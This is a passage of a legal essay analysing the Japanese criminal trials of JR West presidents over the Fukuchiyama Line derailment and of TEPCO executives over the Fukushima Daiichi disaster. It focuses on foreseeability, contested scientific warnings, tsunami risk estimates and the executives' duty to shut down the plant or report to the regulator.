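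A legal requirement cannot be the whole explanation. In the case note *福知山線列車脱線転覆事故最高裁決定*, Okabe Masato (2018) cites the Supreme Court's 1990 decision on the Sennichi Building fire, in which the court found a duty to take every possible measure to stop the fire spreading, whether or not a statute required it. Okabe attributes the difference to scale. A hotel manager has one building to make safe, so even a low degree of foreseeability can justify demanding full precautions, but a railway president would have had to protect thousands of curves or know which one to protect first.

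In Okabe's analogy, foreseeability worth 20 points can support a duty worth 20 points, but not one worth 60. Okabe thinks JR West had already met the smaller duty because it was gradually installing ATS across its network. That is rather generous to the company, which gave little weight to the risk of overturning when it chose curves for ATS and did not approve the equipment for this line until 2003.

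Onuki did not estimate the cost of the larger duty. Protecting 2,000 curves at about ¥1 million each would have cost about ¥2 billion. In 1997 JR West approved more than ¥7.2 billion for improved ATS on the Tokaido and Sanyo lines, including about ¥9.6 million for trackside equipment for curves. After the accident it fitted ATS to 1,292 curves. The ¥2 billion is a rough figure, since some curves would have cost more than this one and trains on other lines might have needed new onboard equipment. Still, money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Onuki's better argument is that it would be harsh to convict three presidents for omitting something that the regulator had not asked for and most other railways had also omitted.

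Scholars disagree about what the ruling means for the sense-of-unease theory. Matsumiya Takaaki thinks it rejected the theory, because the court refused to base the duty on general knowledge. Okabe thinks the court applied the theory's method by matching the duty to the degree of foreseeability. The presidents would have been acquitted on either reading, which supports Maeda's view that the choice of theory matters little.

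### Whether ignorance protects executives

Much of the reasoning in these cases depends on what JR West had not found out. The company had not calculated the overturning risk of its curves or ranked them by danger, and its presidents rarely saw information about any single curve. If an engineer had applied Kunieda's formula in 1997 and sent the president a list with this curve near the top, the president would have known where to spend about ¥1 million, and doing nothing would have been very hard to defend. Executives therefore seem to be better protected from conviction when their company studies its dangers less.

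Seniority makes the problem worse, because detailed information tends to stay lower down. After the ruling, Japan Today's *The latest court decision showed the reality that the higher corporate officials* quoted the retired judge Yasuhara Hiroshi as saying that the higher an official's rank, the harder it is to establish criminal responsibility for a major accident. The prosecutors had faced a version of this problem with Yamazaki, and argued that only he could have brought together what the different departments knew, since nobody else had considered the curve. The judges replied that even if there was nobody else to give the order, convicting him still required the same degree of foreseeability.

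Maeda finds this objection persuasive and applies it to railways as well as nuclear power, though perhaps not to the same degree. But he holds that the prosecution must still prove enough foreseeability to create the duty, judged by the standard of an ordinary transport operator and in light of past accidents. On this view, an executive's ignorance is a defence only if a competent person in the same position would have shared it. The Kobe judges took the same approach when they compared Yamazaki with the person one would expect to be in charge of safety at a large railway. If other railways had been using the formula to choose curves for ATS, JR West could not have avoided comparison with them by saying it had not read the formula.

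Justice Onuki noted that JR West was already installing ATS on the line, and saw no reason to think the presidents had knowingly postponed protecting this curve or had needed to avoid learning about its danger. By this reasoning, an executive who cancelled a study for fear of its findings would presumably be in a weaker position.

These replies work for a careless company in a careful industry, but not when the whole industry is careless. No railway compared approach speeds with overturning speeds to choose which curves to protect, so each company's omission helped to excuse the others. The calculation was not especially difficult, and within five weeks of the accident the transport ministry was having railways across Japan carry it out. A regulator or other outside body can correct this kind of shared ignorance before an accident, whereas a criminal court that follows Maeda's standard has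 to judge by what the industry knew at the time.

When the remedy is cheap, executives have less incentive to stay ignorant than the objection implies. If JR West had studied this curve, it would probably have paid for the equipment, and there would have been no accident or trial. Executives have more reason to avoid a study that might reveal a danger too expensive to remove, because the study would then create a duty the company did not want to meet.

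JR West later accepted the kind of responsibility that the courts could not place on its presidents. In *朝向未來實現鐵路安全之路*, the Chinese version of a safety statement written nearly sixteen years after the derailment, the company called the derailment an organisational accident and asked why it had not fitted ATS to the curve sooner. It also questioned its tight timetable and its treatment of train crews, which many had seen as punitive. The Japan Times reported that the 2017 ruling prompted calls for a law letting prosecutors charge companies over such accidents.

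## The TEPCO trial: whether the 2002 earthquake assessment was warning enough

TEPCO had known since spring 2008 of the calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, whereas nobody at JR West had calculated the danger of the curve near Amagasaki. The criminal trial of TEPCO's executives was largely about whether the 2002 government assessment behind that calculation was reliable enough to oblige them to act.

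### The accident and the charge

At 2.46 p.m. on 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan, about 178 km from the plant. The three operating reactors stopped automatically, and diesel generators took over powering the cooling systems. About fifty minutes later a tsunami wave came over the breakwater and flooded the main site. The generators failed within two or three minutes. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor stops, and without cooling the water in the three reactors fell below the top of the fuel. A chemical reaction in the fuel's metal casing produced large amounts of hydrogen, which exploded in the unit 1 building on 12 March and in the unit 3 building on 14 March. More than 160,000 people left their homes, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*.

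The charge, as summarised by the Supreme Court of Japan (2025), covered 13 people injured in the explosions and 44 people who died. Most of the dead were patients or care-home residents who endured long journeys and waits during the evacuation. One was a hospital patient whose doctors had to leave.

Katsumata Tsunehisa became TEPCO's president in October 2002 and its chairman in June 2008. Takekuro Ichiro ran the nuclear division from 2005 to 2010, with Muto Sakae as his deputy and then his successor. The designated attorneys sought five-year prison sentences for all three. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them on 19 September 2019, the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals on 18 January 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal on 5 March 2025. The Supreme Court considered only whether the lower courts' view was unreasonable, so the fullest reasoning is in the judgment of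 the Tokyo High Court (2023).

The prosecution had to prove that the executives could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the plant's 10-metre main site, but not that they could have foreseen a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, which was far larger than anything in the 2002 assessment.

### From the assessment to Muto's decision

In February 2002 a panel of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. An engineer starts with the past earthquakes most relevant to the site and fits a model of the fault to the heights that old tsunamis reached along the coast. The engineer then varies the fault's depth, direction and angle within reasonable limits, repeats the calculation many times and designs for the worst result. The panel defined source areas along the Japan Trench off Sanriku in the north and off Boso in the south, but none between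 them, off Fukushima and Ibaraki. For Fukushima Daiichi the method gave a highest water level of 5.7 metres.

On 31 July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published its long-term assessment. Part of it concerned tsunami earthquakes, in which a fault slips so slowly that people may feel little shaking even though the tsunami is large. The headquarters counted three along the trench in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. The last killed about 22,000 people. The headquarters treated the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, a strip about 800 km long, as a single zone and concluded that a similar earthquake could occur anywhere in it. The citizens' panel later relied on the resulting estimate of a 20 per cent chance within thirty years.

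In August the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, asked TEPCO whether its Pacific plants were safe. TEPCO's engineers answered that there was no historical record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima or Ibaraki, and that the plates met differently there than off Sanriku. They said they would include the assessment in a later study of probabilities. One of them emailed a seismologist from the drafting panel to ask the basis for its conclusion. The seismologist replied only that opinion had been divided, but the panel had concluded such an earthquake could happen anywhere.

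On 24 March 2003 the headquarters graded the reliability of its forecasts from A (high) to D (low). For tsunami earthquakes along the trench, it graded its forecast of their size A, but its forecasts of their area and probability C, meaning "somewhat low".

The question became pressing in September 2006, when the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its seismic guideline for reactors. Plants now had to withstand even an extremely rare tsunami if it was reasonable to suppose that one might occur during the plant's lifetime. The regulator told operators to check existing plants against the guideline. TEPCO's civil engineers doubted that Fukushima Daiichi could pass unless the company took account of the 2002 assessment, and in January 2008 they commissioned a tsunami calculation based on it from an affiliated engineering company. That company took the standard model of the 1896 earthquake, moved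 it south along the trench and varied its details as the civil engineers' method prescribed. In March it reported a highest result of 15.707 metres, at the southern end of the site. If TEPCO built a vertical wall around the site, the water would rise to 19.933 metres against it.

Muto learned of the calculation on 10 June 2008. His staff told him that the headquarters had given no clear grounds for its single zone and that its view was unreliable. They said TEPCO would have to adopt it anyway, because experts involved in the safety check wanted it included. Muto asked for more detail on the probabilities and on possible countermeasures. At a second meeting on 31 July, he heard that an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take at least four years. He decided that TEPCO would finish the check with the existing method, ask the civil engineering society to study the question,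 and build whatever the study showed was necessary.

TEPCO's staff explained this plan to leading academics and other power companies, and the Tokyo High Court found that nobody objected in the end. One academic, a senior member of the committee that had issued the assessment, told them that TEPCO would need positive evidence to set it aside, and suggested looking for deposits left by old tsunamis. Muto told Takekuro about the calculation in August 2008. Katsumata heard a manager mention at a meeting in February 2009 that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres possible, but there was no evidence that anyone explained the basis for this. The society had not finished its study when the tsunami came.

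Critics believe that TEPCO had already decided to act and that Muto reversed the decision. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, writes in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* that the executive committee had approved the measures which the defendants then delayed and rejected. A TEPCO manager similarly told prosecutors that a meeting on 16 February 2008 had agreed to use the assessment in the safety check. The judges doubted this account. The meeting's papers included a proposal to raise the expected tsunami height to 7.7 metres or more. But the notes of the discussion did not mention tsunamis, the 15.707-metre result did not yet exist, and in May a TEPCO engineer was still telling other power companies that the policy was undecided.

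### Why the judges doubted the assessment

The High Court agreed that the assessment was the work of many specialists in a government body and that nobody could simply overlook it. But it held that the assessment was not information that would make the people running the plant recognise a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 metres. The Supreme Court found that conclusion reasonable.

The judges objected mainly that the headquarters had given little positive support for treating the whole trench as one zone. Its explanation took only a few sentences. The panel reasoned that past cases were too few to show that tsunami earthquakes happened only off Sanriku, and that the plate boundary had the same structure all along the trench, so a similar earthquake might occur anywhere along it. Yet several published papers had described differences between north and south, including in the wedge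 of sediment that piles up where one plate slides under another. Many seismologists thought this wedge influenced tsunami earthquakes. Three weeks before the assessment was published, the committee's chairman had suggested considering smaller zones in future. The judges concluded that the panel had no evidence of an earthquake off Fukushima and had included the area because it could not rule one out.

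They also relied on the headquarters' low confidence in its own forecast. In a preface, the headquarters had warned disaster planners to bear in mind that its probabilities contained errors. The designated attorneys replied that the headquarters had added this passage at the Cabinet Office's request, for administrative and financial reasons. The High Court gave weight to the preface and considered that the two C grades together made the forecast's reliability "considerably low".

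The grades do not support so strong a conclusion. Under the headquarters' grading rules, a zone of this kind gets a C for area if it has had one to three similar earthquakes, and a B if it has had four or more. For probability, two to four earthquakes mean a C and ten or more mean an A. Both Cs therefore followed from the same fact, that the record contained only three earthquakes, and the High Court in effect counted it twice. At one earthquake every 133 years, an A for probability would require about 1,300 years of good records, and the headquarters thought it had probably missed earthquakes from before the seventeenth century. A C was a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 20 per cent, but the true figure could as easily have been higher as lower.

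The next reason was that other public bodies had not fully adopted the assessment. The panel of the Central Disaster Management Council, which plans national disaster prevention, received a summary of it in October 2003. But in January 2006 the panel left earthquakes between the plates off Fukushima and Ibaraki out of its planning. The two prefectures did not use the assessment in their tsunami flood maps either. The nuclear regulator classed the 2009 revision as reference information only. Another utility, Tohoku Electric, also did not use the assessment when it rechecked its Onagawa nuclear plant.

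The attorneys answered that general disaster planning has different needs from nuclear safety, and that the regulator had uncritically followed TEPCO. The High Court saw no sign that the planners had left out the assessment because their work concerned ordinary disasters. But the court also quoted a criterion from the council's panel that suggests they did. The panel excluded earthquakes that were not known to have recurred, reasoning that they must recur at long intervals and were unlikely to happen again soon. That is a sensible way to decide where to build evacuation routes first, but a poor guide for a nuclear plant, which has to survive events much rarer than those a prefecture plans for.

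Finally, the judges thought the 2008 tsunami calculation had combined two incompatible methods. The civil engineers' method assumed that past tsunamis had shown where an earthquake was plausible, and it varied the fault's details to allow for the remaining uncertainty. The affiliated company applied it to an area the civil engineers had left blank, where it was uncertain whether such an earthquake could happen at all. The High Court thought this added one kind of uncertainty to another. The 2002 assessment and the civil engineers' method had appeared within six months of each other and some specialists had worked on both, yet the two documents divided the trench quite differently. The court thought it unreasonable to expect a plant operator to see them as parts of one calculation.

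This last reason is the weakest. The High Court itself recognised that the civil engineers had left the area blank because they lacked reliable data from past tsunamis, not because they thought an earthquake there was impossible. Justice Kusano Koichi agreed with the Supreme Court of Japan's decision but wrote separately about TEPCO's failure to report the calculation promptly to the regulator. He described the 15.707-metre figure as the result of applying the method correctly to the assessment.

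### The seismologists and the Tokai No. 2 plant

The designated attorneys asked the judges to presume that a government body's considered view was reliable unless there was a specific reason to doubt it. They argued that the three historical earthquakes and the shared plate structure justified treating the trench as one zone, and that no specialist had openly criticised the assessment in the headquarters' panels or at academic meetings. The High Court refused because such a presumption would shift the burden of proof to the defence.

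The seismologists who gave evidence disagreed. The head of the panel that produced the assessment and another seismologist on the panel testified that its discussions had drawn on a 1980 paper by Fukao and Kanjo, who had found a particular type of slow earthquake concentrated in a band along the trench. The judges pointed out that the assessment did not cite this paper. The senior committee member whom TEPCO later consulted told prosecutors that there was one continuous plate, so an earthquake like those off Sanriku could also happen in the adjacent area off Fukushima. Other specialists were unconvinced. One said that grouping areas with different sea floors was a rough argument, though perhaps the only way to produce any forecast for Fukushima.

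Surveys from before the disaster show better how opinion was divided, because nobody yet knew what would happen. In the civil engineering society's 2004 survey, 35 of 36 people replied. They divided a weight of 1 between the view that tsunami earthquakes occur only off Sanriku and Boso and the view that they can occur anywhere along the trench. The five seismologists gave "anywhere" an average of 0.62, compared with 0.41 among all respondents. The society repeated the survey a few years later and received 34 replies from 39 people, according to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *ロジックツリーの重みのアンケート結果(平成20年度)* (2014). This time eleven specialists gave an average weight of 0.35 to "only Sanriku and Boso", 0.32 to "anywhere, but with less slip in the south", and 0.33 to "anywhere, and like the 1896 earthquake". Nearly two-thirds of the specialists' weight went to views on which a tsunami earthquake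 could happen off Fukushima.

The High Court replied that opinions varied widely, that respondents might have understood the questions differently, and that the survey lacked the careful procedure American experts recommend for measuring scientific opinion. These are good reasons not to treat the averages as a scientific consensus, especially since the first group had only five seismologists. But the attorneys did not need a consensus to show that many specialists took the danger seriously.

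Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama (2020) go much further in *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*, calling the 2011 earthquake a "high-probability event" because large earthquakes and tsunamis had struck the north-eastern coast in 869, 1611, 1793, 1896 and 1933. The seismologists disagreed about whether an earthquake like that of 1896 could happen off Fukushima, and these dates do not settle that question. The earthquake of 869 is the most relevant, since researchers were finding deposits from its tsunami on the plains further north. A calculation for TEPCO in November 2008 put the height of a tsunami from such an earthquake at about 9 metres, just below the level of the main site.

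The attorneys also pointed to the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant, further south on the same coast. Its operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had carried out tsunami protection work, which the attorneys argued was based on the 2002 assessment. The District Court found that the company had set separate earthquake sources for the northern and southern parts of the trench, whereas the headquarters had treated them as a single zone. It also noted that the company had never shut down the plant because of the tsunami risk.

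Even with the trench divided in this way, Fukushima Daiichi would not have been safe. In August 2008 TEPCO received a second calculation, based on a model of the 1677 Boso earthquake instead of the 1896 one. It gave a tsunami height of 13.552 metres, still more than three metres above the site. The High Court discounted this figure too, partly because the affiliated company had simplified a model with uneven slip and the civil engineers had not yet agreed on how to handle such models.

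Tokai No. 2 therefore only partly helps the attorneys. Another operator, with the same regulator and access to the same research, thought the danger off the southern trench worth spending money on, which makes it harder to accept that the science was too immature for any practical use. But the case does not show that anyone in the industry thought a reactor should stop while the works were under way, as the attorneys said TEPCO's should have.

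### How large the risk was

The headquarters' figure of 20 per cent can be derived from three earthquakes in 400 years, or one every 133 years on average. If the earthquakes occur at random, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/133), which is 20 per cent for thirty years and about 0.7 per cent for a single year.

This is the chance of an earthquake somewhere in the zone, and most of the zone is far from Fukushima. The fault that slipped in 1896 was about 200 km long, a quarter of the zone's length. The headquarters therefore estimated that a given 200-km segment would have such an earthquake about once in 530 years. The same formula gives a chance of 5.5 per cent in thirty years, which the headquarters rounded to 6, or about 0.2 per cent a year.

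In April 2006 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission proposed safety goals for power reactors. Under these goals, serious damage to a reactor core should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years, and failure of the containment around it no more than about once in 100,000 years. The table compares the goals with the estimates in the TEPCO case.

| Event | Chance per year | Average interval |
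|---|---|---|
| Tsunami earthquake anywhere in the zone | about 0.7% | 133 years |
| Tsunami earthquake in one 200-km segment | about 0.2% | 530 years |
| Goal for core damage | 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| Goal for containment failure | 0.001% | 100,000 years |
| Tsunami above 10 m at units 1–4 (analysis of December 2004) | slightly below 0.001% | over 100,000 years |
| Tsunami above 10 m at unit 6 (briefing of June 2008) | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 years |
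| Tsunami above 10 m at unit 4 (analysis of March 2011) | slightly below 0.01% | over 10,000 years |

The chance of an earthquake in one segment was about 19 times the goal for core damage and 190 times the goal for containment failure. But not every such earthquake would cause an accident. The 15.707-metre figure was the highest of many results, and a similar earthquake at another point in the segment, or with a different slip, might have produced a tsunami of less than 10 metres at the plant. The plant would meet the goal for core damage only if no more than about one in 19 of these earthquakes damaged the core. The High Court accepted that water above the 10-metre site might lead directly to core damage, because the plant's designers had relied on keeping the site dry.

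TEPCO had commissioned an analysis of how often a tsunami would exceed 10 metres. The 2004 version gave equal weight to the two views about where tsunami earthquakes occur, and estimated the frequency at slightly less than once in 100,000 years. The High Court thought the technique immature, but observed that the result was broadly within the safety goals.

The later estimates were less reassuring. The figure that Muto's staff showed him in June 2008 was above the goal for containment failure. It was for unit 6, whose buildings stood at 13 metres, while those of units 1 to 4, on the same coast, stood at 10. In the analysis that TEPCO received on 28 March 2011, seventeen days after the disaster, the risk was roughly ten times the 2004 estimate, even though an earthquake off Fukushima like that of 1896 was given only a quarter of the weight. TEPCO's engineers may have seen preliminary results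 before the disaster, but the court found no evidence that they had passed them on.

The judges rejected the warning because of its quality and how it had been received, not because of these numbers. The High Court held that, since the executives had no duty to accept the assessment, probabilities calculated from it could not create a duty either. The Supreme Court did not mention the 20 per cent figure in its own reasons. No judge held that a risk of 20 per cent in thirty years, or 6 per cent for one segment, would have been too small to matter if the forecast had been well supported.

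Maeda, who found the High Court's judgment persuasive, argues that natural science cannot determine the probability at which a duty to act begins, because stopping a power plant also affects people's safety. That is true, and courts should weigh the probability against those effects, but it does not justify ignoring the probability when experts disagree about it.

### A test for contested warnings

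Under these rulings, a contested scientific warning makes a danger foreseeable only if it would have led a competent person running the business to see the danger as a realistic possibility. The judges considered how much positive evidence the scientists had given, how confident they were in their conclusion, and whether regulators and other responsible bodies had acted on it. The prosecution must prove foreseeability beyond reasonable doubt, using only what people knew at the time. The headquarters' February 2019 revision kept the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, but it did not help the prosecution because it came after the accident.

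The test works worst for the rarest disasters. An earthquake that returns every few centuries leaves few records, so scientists will seldom have strong evidence of where the next one will strike. They will tend to disagree and to give their own forecasts low confidence ratings. Authorities that mostly deal with more frequent dangers will be slow to act. All of this can be true whether the risk is serious or negligible. The points the judges cited showed that the evidence for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima was thin, but not that the area was safe from one.

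The High Court's answer about the burden of proof does not fully meet this criticism. The prosecution had to prove what the executives knew and could have found out, but much of this was not in doubt. Muto and Takekuro knew that a government body thought such an earthquake possible and that a calculation based on its view put the water far above the site. The standard of care determines whether someone who runs a nuclear plant must act on a danger that experts can neither confirm nor exclude. A court can hold that they must without presuming anything against the defendant.

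The test also makes it safer for executives to refer a difficult question to experts. The High Court thought Muto's referral was reasonable, and it took the unfinished study as further evidence that the science was not ready to act on. The attorneys argued that the executives should at least have followed the study's progress. By December 2010, they said, the civil engineers had practically agreed to assume an earthquake like that of 1677 off Fukushima, which would have supported the 13.552-metre result. The court replied that this would have required the executives to develop a usable forecast ahead of the experts. That reply is too generous to the executives, who could easily have asked how the study was going. It is uncertain, though, whether the answer would have led to any protection in the three months that remained before the tsunami.

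The best defence of the test is that executives receive many warnings and cannot stop work for each one. In 2019, Judge Nagafuchi Kenichi said that nobody could operate a nuclear plant if operators had to predict and prepare for every possible tsunami, World Nuclear News reported. The 2002 assessment was a much more serious warning than that remark suggests. But the attorneys were asking the court to find that the executives had a duty to shut down the reactors, and the uncertainty that excuses an executive for not doing so might not excuse one who refused to fit watertight doors.

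## The TEPCO trial: shutting down the plant and the report that came too late

By the time of judgment, the only omission left in the case was the failure to stop the reactors, so the judges never had to decide whether the executives should have fitted watertight doors. The designated attorneys had themselves done much to narrow the case this way.

### From five measures to one

According to the attorneys, a careful operator would have protected the plant with a sea wall, barriers across the buildings' openings, watertight doors on the rooms with vital equipment, and spare pumps and power supplies on high ground. It would have kept the reactors shut down until all of this was ready.

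In pre-trial proceedings to identify the disputed issues, the attorneys said they did not plan to argue that completing the works would have prevented the accident. They also never said when TEPCO would have had to start the works to finish them by March 2011. The District Court therefore narrowed the alleged duty to stopping the reactors by early March 2011, and the Tokyo High Court agreed.

The attorneys nevertheless claimed in their closing argument that the four works would have saved the plant. They relied on a witness who had called such works physically possible. Kaido Yuichi, a lawyer for the complainants, likewise reported in *東電福島原発刑事訴訟中間報告* (Kaido 2018) a TEPCO employee's testimony that the company could have built a sea wall. But even if TEPCO could have built a wall, the wall might not have stopped this tsunami.

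The High Court's main objection was that walls based on the 2008 calculation would have faced the wrong direction. In the calculation, water came onto the site mainly from the south. By that calculation, TEPCO would have needed a southern wall with its top 17.5 to 22 metres above the reference sea level, but no wall in front of units 1 to 4. The tsunami of 11 March came over the seafront from the east and may have exceeded 17 metres in places. TEPCO's engineers later worked out that keeping it out would have also required a wall along the seafront, and a height of about 24 metres on part of the southern side where 17.5 had seemed enough. The Supreme Court of Japan noted the same difference in direction in its 2022 judgment on the state's liability.

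Watertight doors raised a similar problem, because engineers design them for an expected depth and force of water. In a simulation of the tsunami calculated in 2008, with no wall, the water around the turbine buildings of units 1 to 3 was about one metre deep. It was at least four or five metres deep in a simulation of the actual tsunami, even with walls designed for the calculated one. The judges added that such equipment needs trained staff and emergency procedures, and that the industry had not yet developed the methods for planning them.

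These findings are persuasive about walls and doors, but less so about equipment on high ground, which would have been useful whichever direction the water came from. The High Court said little about this equipment except that the other three works might have made it unnecessary. *上申書－結果回避可能性について－* (Kawai, Yasuda and Kaido, 2013), a petition to prosecutors, proposed parking generator vehicles above the plant and running a cable to unit 1 from unit 6, where an air-cooled diesel generator survived the tsunami. TEPCO had considered such a cable in 2006, at a cost of several billion yen, and laid one on 25 April 2011, after the accident.

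According to the same petition, switchboards were flooded and debris was scattered across the site, so the power might not have reached the pumps. The High Court held that the attorneys had not shown at what point any single measure would have interrupted the sequence of events.

### Why stopping the reactors required a stronger warning

The High Court then based the required degree of foreseeability on the only remaining measure, shutting down the plant. It regarded a shutdown as a serious step for a utility that was legally required to supply electricity and generated a significant share of it at Fukushima Daiichi. The judges said a shutdown could threaten the region's supply, and with it residents' lives and livelihoods, so TEPCO could not order one on vague grounds. The District Court had also considered that, with no accident and no government order, TEPCO would have had to convince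 local authorities, government agencies and Tohoku Electric that a shutdown was necessary.

A long shutdown was the measure most likely to have prevented the accident, but the attorneys needed the strongest evidence of danger to show that it was required. Weaker evidence might have been enough to require the works, but they could not prove that the works would have succeeded.

On appeal, the attorneys tried to avoid the choice. They argued that running a plant without the protection it needs is an impermissible danger, so any warning strong enough to require a sea wall also required a shutdown until the wall was ready. The High Court replied that the attorneys had chosen the issue themselves before the trial. It also said they were asking TEPCO to stop its reactors while it built defences that would have failed.

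That last reply is weak because an interim shutdown is meant to protect people during the works, however good or bad the works are. A better answer is that a duty to repair something includes a duty to stop using it in the meantime only if the risk during the repairs is high enough. At the estimated rate of one in 530 years, the chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima during four years of construction was about 0.75 per cent. The proposed safety goal for core damage corresponded to a limit of about 0.04 per cent over the same period. Not every such earthquake would have flooded the site, and the judges distrusted the estimate, but this comparison was needed to assess the attorneys' argument.

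The attorneys also complained that the District Court had cited the duty to supply power without examining what a shutdown would have done. An earlier shutdown at TEPCO provides some evidence. In July 2007 an earthquake stopped all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its plant in Niigata Prefecture. Two of them had a capacity of 1,356 megawatts each, according to CNIC. Together they exceeded the combined capacity of the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi on the day of the tsunami, which was about 2,030 megawatts. According to Kawai and colleagues, the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors had to pass the government's seismic check before restarting, and only four had returned to commercial operation by February 2011.

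TEPCO had therefore managed for years without a very large plant. But the comparison also helps the defence, because every reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was still out of service in the summer of 2008, so closing Fukushima Daiichi as well would have been much harder then than in early 2011. An earthquake had also struck Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, while the danger at Fukushima was only forecast. Hamaoka, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, is the petition's closer example. Chubu Electric decided in December 2008 to scrap two old reactors there rather than strengthen them against a predicted earthquake.

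### Whether delay made a shutdown the only option

Acquitting the executives this way seems somewhat circular. An operator that waits long enough runs out of time for cheap remedies and is left with only the one that needs the most evidence. In their 2015 petition, Kawai and colleagues accused the prosecutors of fatalism, saying they excused people who had done nothing by arguing that no measure would have worked.

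The dates support this objection only in part. Muto learned of the 15.707-metre result thirty-three months before the tsunami. The offshore breakwater needed at least four years, and the prosecutors estimated that moving batteries and cables would take more than three. On these figures, neither of the slower remedies would have been ready by March 2011, even if Muto had ordered it the day he learned of the result instead of postponing a decision.

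The estimates may have been too long. Kawai and colleagues point out that Chubu Electric built a 1.6-km wall at Hamaoka, rising 22 metres above sea level, in about a year. But that was after the Fukushima accident, when nobody doubted the need. A wall built that quickly at Fukushima Daiichi would still have been designed from the 2008 calculation and would have left the seafront open.

TEPCO's earlier delay did more harm. The company had the government's assessment in August 2002 but did not calculate a tsunami height from it until 2008. In October 2006 the regulator told operators to consider what would happen to their emergency seawater pumps in a tsunami above the design height. TEPCO answered in April 2007 that it would look into waterproofing the pump motors. The Niigata earthquake struck three months later, and TEPCO moved its engineers to earthquake protection. The High Court found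 no evidence that any of the three defendants knew the details of the assessment before June 2008. The charge of circularity is therefore fair against TEPCO as a company, but much less fair against the defendants.

In a January 2019 talk to supporters of the prosecution, Kaido said the reactors should have been stopped by December 2010 at the latest. According to the attorneys, the civil engineers had nearly settled the question by then. If December 2010 is the right date, a shutdown was the only measure still possible in time once the evidence was strong enough. Kaido called the referral to the engineers a way of buying time. But the executives were not necessarily stalling, because a court that demands strong evidence before a shutdown has to expect executives to wait for it.

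### Whether any risk was permissible

An accident at a nuclear plant can make a whole region uninhabitable, which could justify setting the required probability very low. Both courts recognised the gravity of such an accident but gave it a limited role. The High Court said that the importance of nuclear safety required operators to examine a warning like the 2002 assessment with particular care, but it did not say that gravity lowered the evidence needed for a shutdown. The District Court warned that overemphasising gravity would make it impossible to run nuclear plants at all, even though the law allowed them.

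Yasuda Takuto starts from the opposite premise, that criminal law permits no risk at such plants. In the passage Maeda quotes, Yasuda adds that the business may continue only if it can guarantee zero risk. Taken literally, this would make every nuclear operator a wrongdoer from the first day, since no engineer can guarantee that. It would also conflict with a licensing system that required protection only against reasonably predictable disasters.

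Yasuda makes a narrower and stronger point, rejecting outright the idea that criminal law would demand only the precautions that let a private company run its plant at a profit. The High Court counted the public's need for electricity and the wider economy in favour of running the plant, but not TEPCO's profits. Yasuda's objection would apply with more force if those public interests were really the company's own costs. The judges gave no figures that would show whether they were.

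Maeda answers that the Supreme Court weighed benefits against dangers even for a nuclear plant, and was right to. He accepts that many people want stricter duties for nuclear operators, but writes that a legal assessment can vary with the sanction attached to it, so a degree of danger too slight for a prison sentence may still matter elsewhere in the law. This is a sound reason for caution in criminal trials, but it does not explain why the gravity of an accident should count for so little when judges decide how much evidence a shutdown requires. In his 2023 commentary, he called the case borderline for criminal liability, as the prosecutors' decision not to charge had shown.

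### Justice Kusano's duty to report

Justice Kusano Koichi practised law from 1980 and later became a partner in a law firm before joining the Supreme Court of Japan in February 2019, according to a biography published by Mie Prefecture. In his supplementary opinion to the court's 2025 decision, he agreed that the charge as framed had to fail. He wrote that executives who shut down a plant on their own judgment would have to justify it to everyone with a stake in the company, and that the evidence of danger was too weak for them to do so.

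He then described what they should have done. He admitted that some readers might find this unnecessary, but thought a Supreme Court justice had a responsibility to help prevent another such tragedy.

Kusano's starting point was that TEPCO did not have to make the decision alone. If a plant failed to meet the government's technical standards, Article 40 of the Electricity Business Act, as it then stood, allowed the industry minister to order the operator to repair, alter or move equipment, or to stop using it temporarily. He therefore thought the executives' most urgent duty was to pass important safety information to the state, which could then use this power.

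He gave three reasons why the 15.707-metre result was information of this kind. The assessment behind it came from an official expert body and carried weight even though some specialists disagreed. TEPCO had already been instructed to check the plant against the new seismic guideline and report the results. A tsunami of that height could also have had an enormous effect on the site. He concluded that TEPCO had to report the result promptly. The company received it by about April 2008 and reported it on 7 March 2011, more than two years and ten months later and four days before the tsunami.

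The duty to report avoids the attorneys' main difficulty. Sending a calculation to the regulator costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt anyone's electricity, so on the usual weighing, a duty to send it should require far less foreseeability than a duty to shut down the plant. Executives who doubted the figure could have said so in the same letter. The state would then have had to decide what to do, and it had legal powers and a view of the whole country's power supply that TEPCO's managers lacked.

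Muto's decision on 31 July 2008 to keep the existing method for the seismic check makes the omission look worse, because it meant TEPCO could have completed the check without showing the regulator the 15.707-metre figure. His staff had told him in June that the final report was due in June 2009, and that they would have to explain publicly why protective works were unfinished.

### What might have happened after April 2008

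An order under Article 40 could lead to a shutdown even if it did not mention one. The law required a government inspection of each reactor at least every thirteen months. The operator had to stop the reactor for the inspection, which included a check against the technical standards. Kusano reasoned that, once the minister had ordered protection against a 15.707-metre tsunami, no inspection could end until that protection was in place. Because the works would have taken years, each of Units 1 to 4 would have stayed shut once its inspection fell due, and all four would have been out of service within thirteen months.

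Kusano did not set a date for the order. The table applies his thirteen-month limit to three possible dates.

| Order issued by | All four reactors stopped by | Time out of service before the tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2008 | 31 August 2009 | at least 18 months |
| 11 February 2009 | 11 March 2010 | at least 12 months |
| 11 February 2010 | 11 March 2011 | possibly none for the last reactor |

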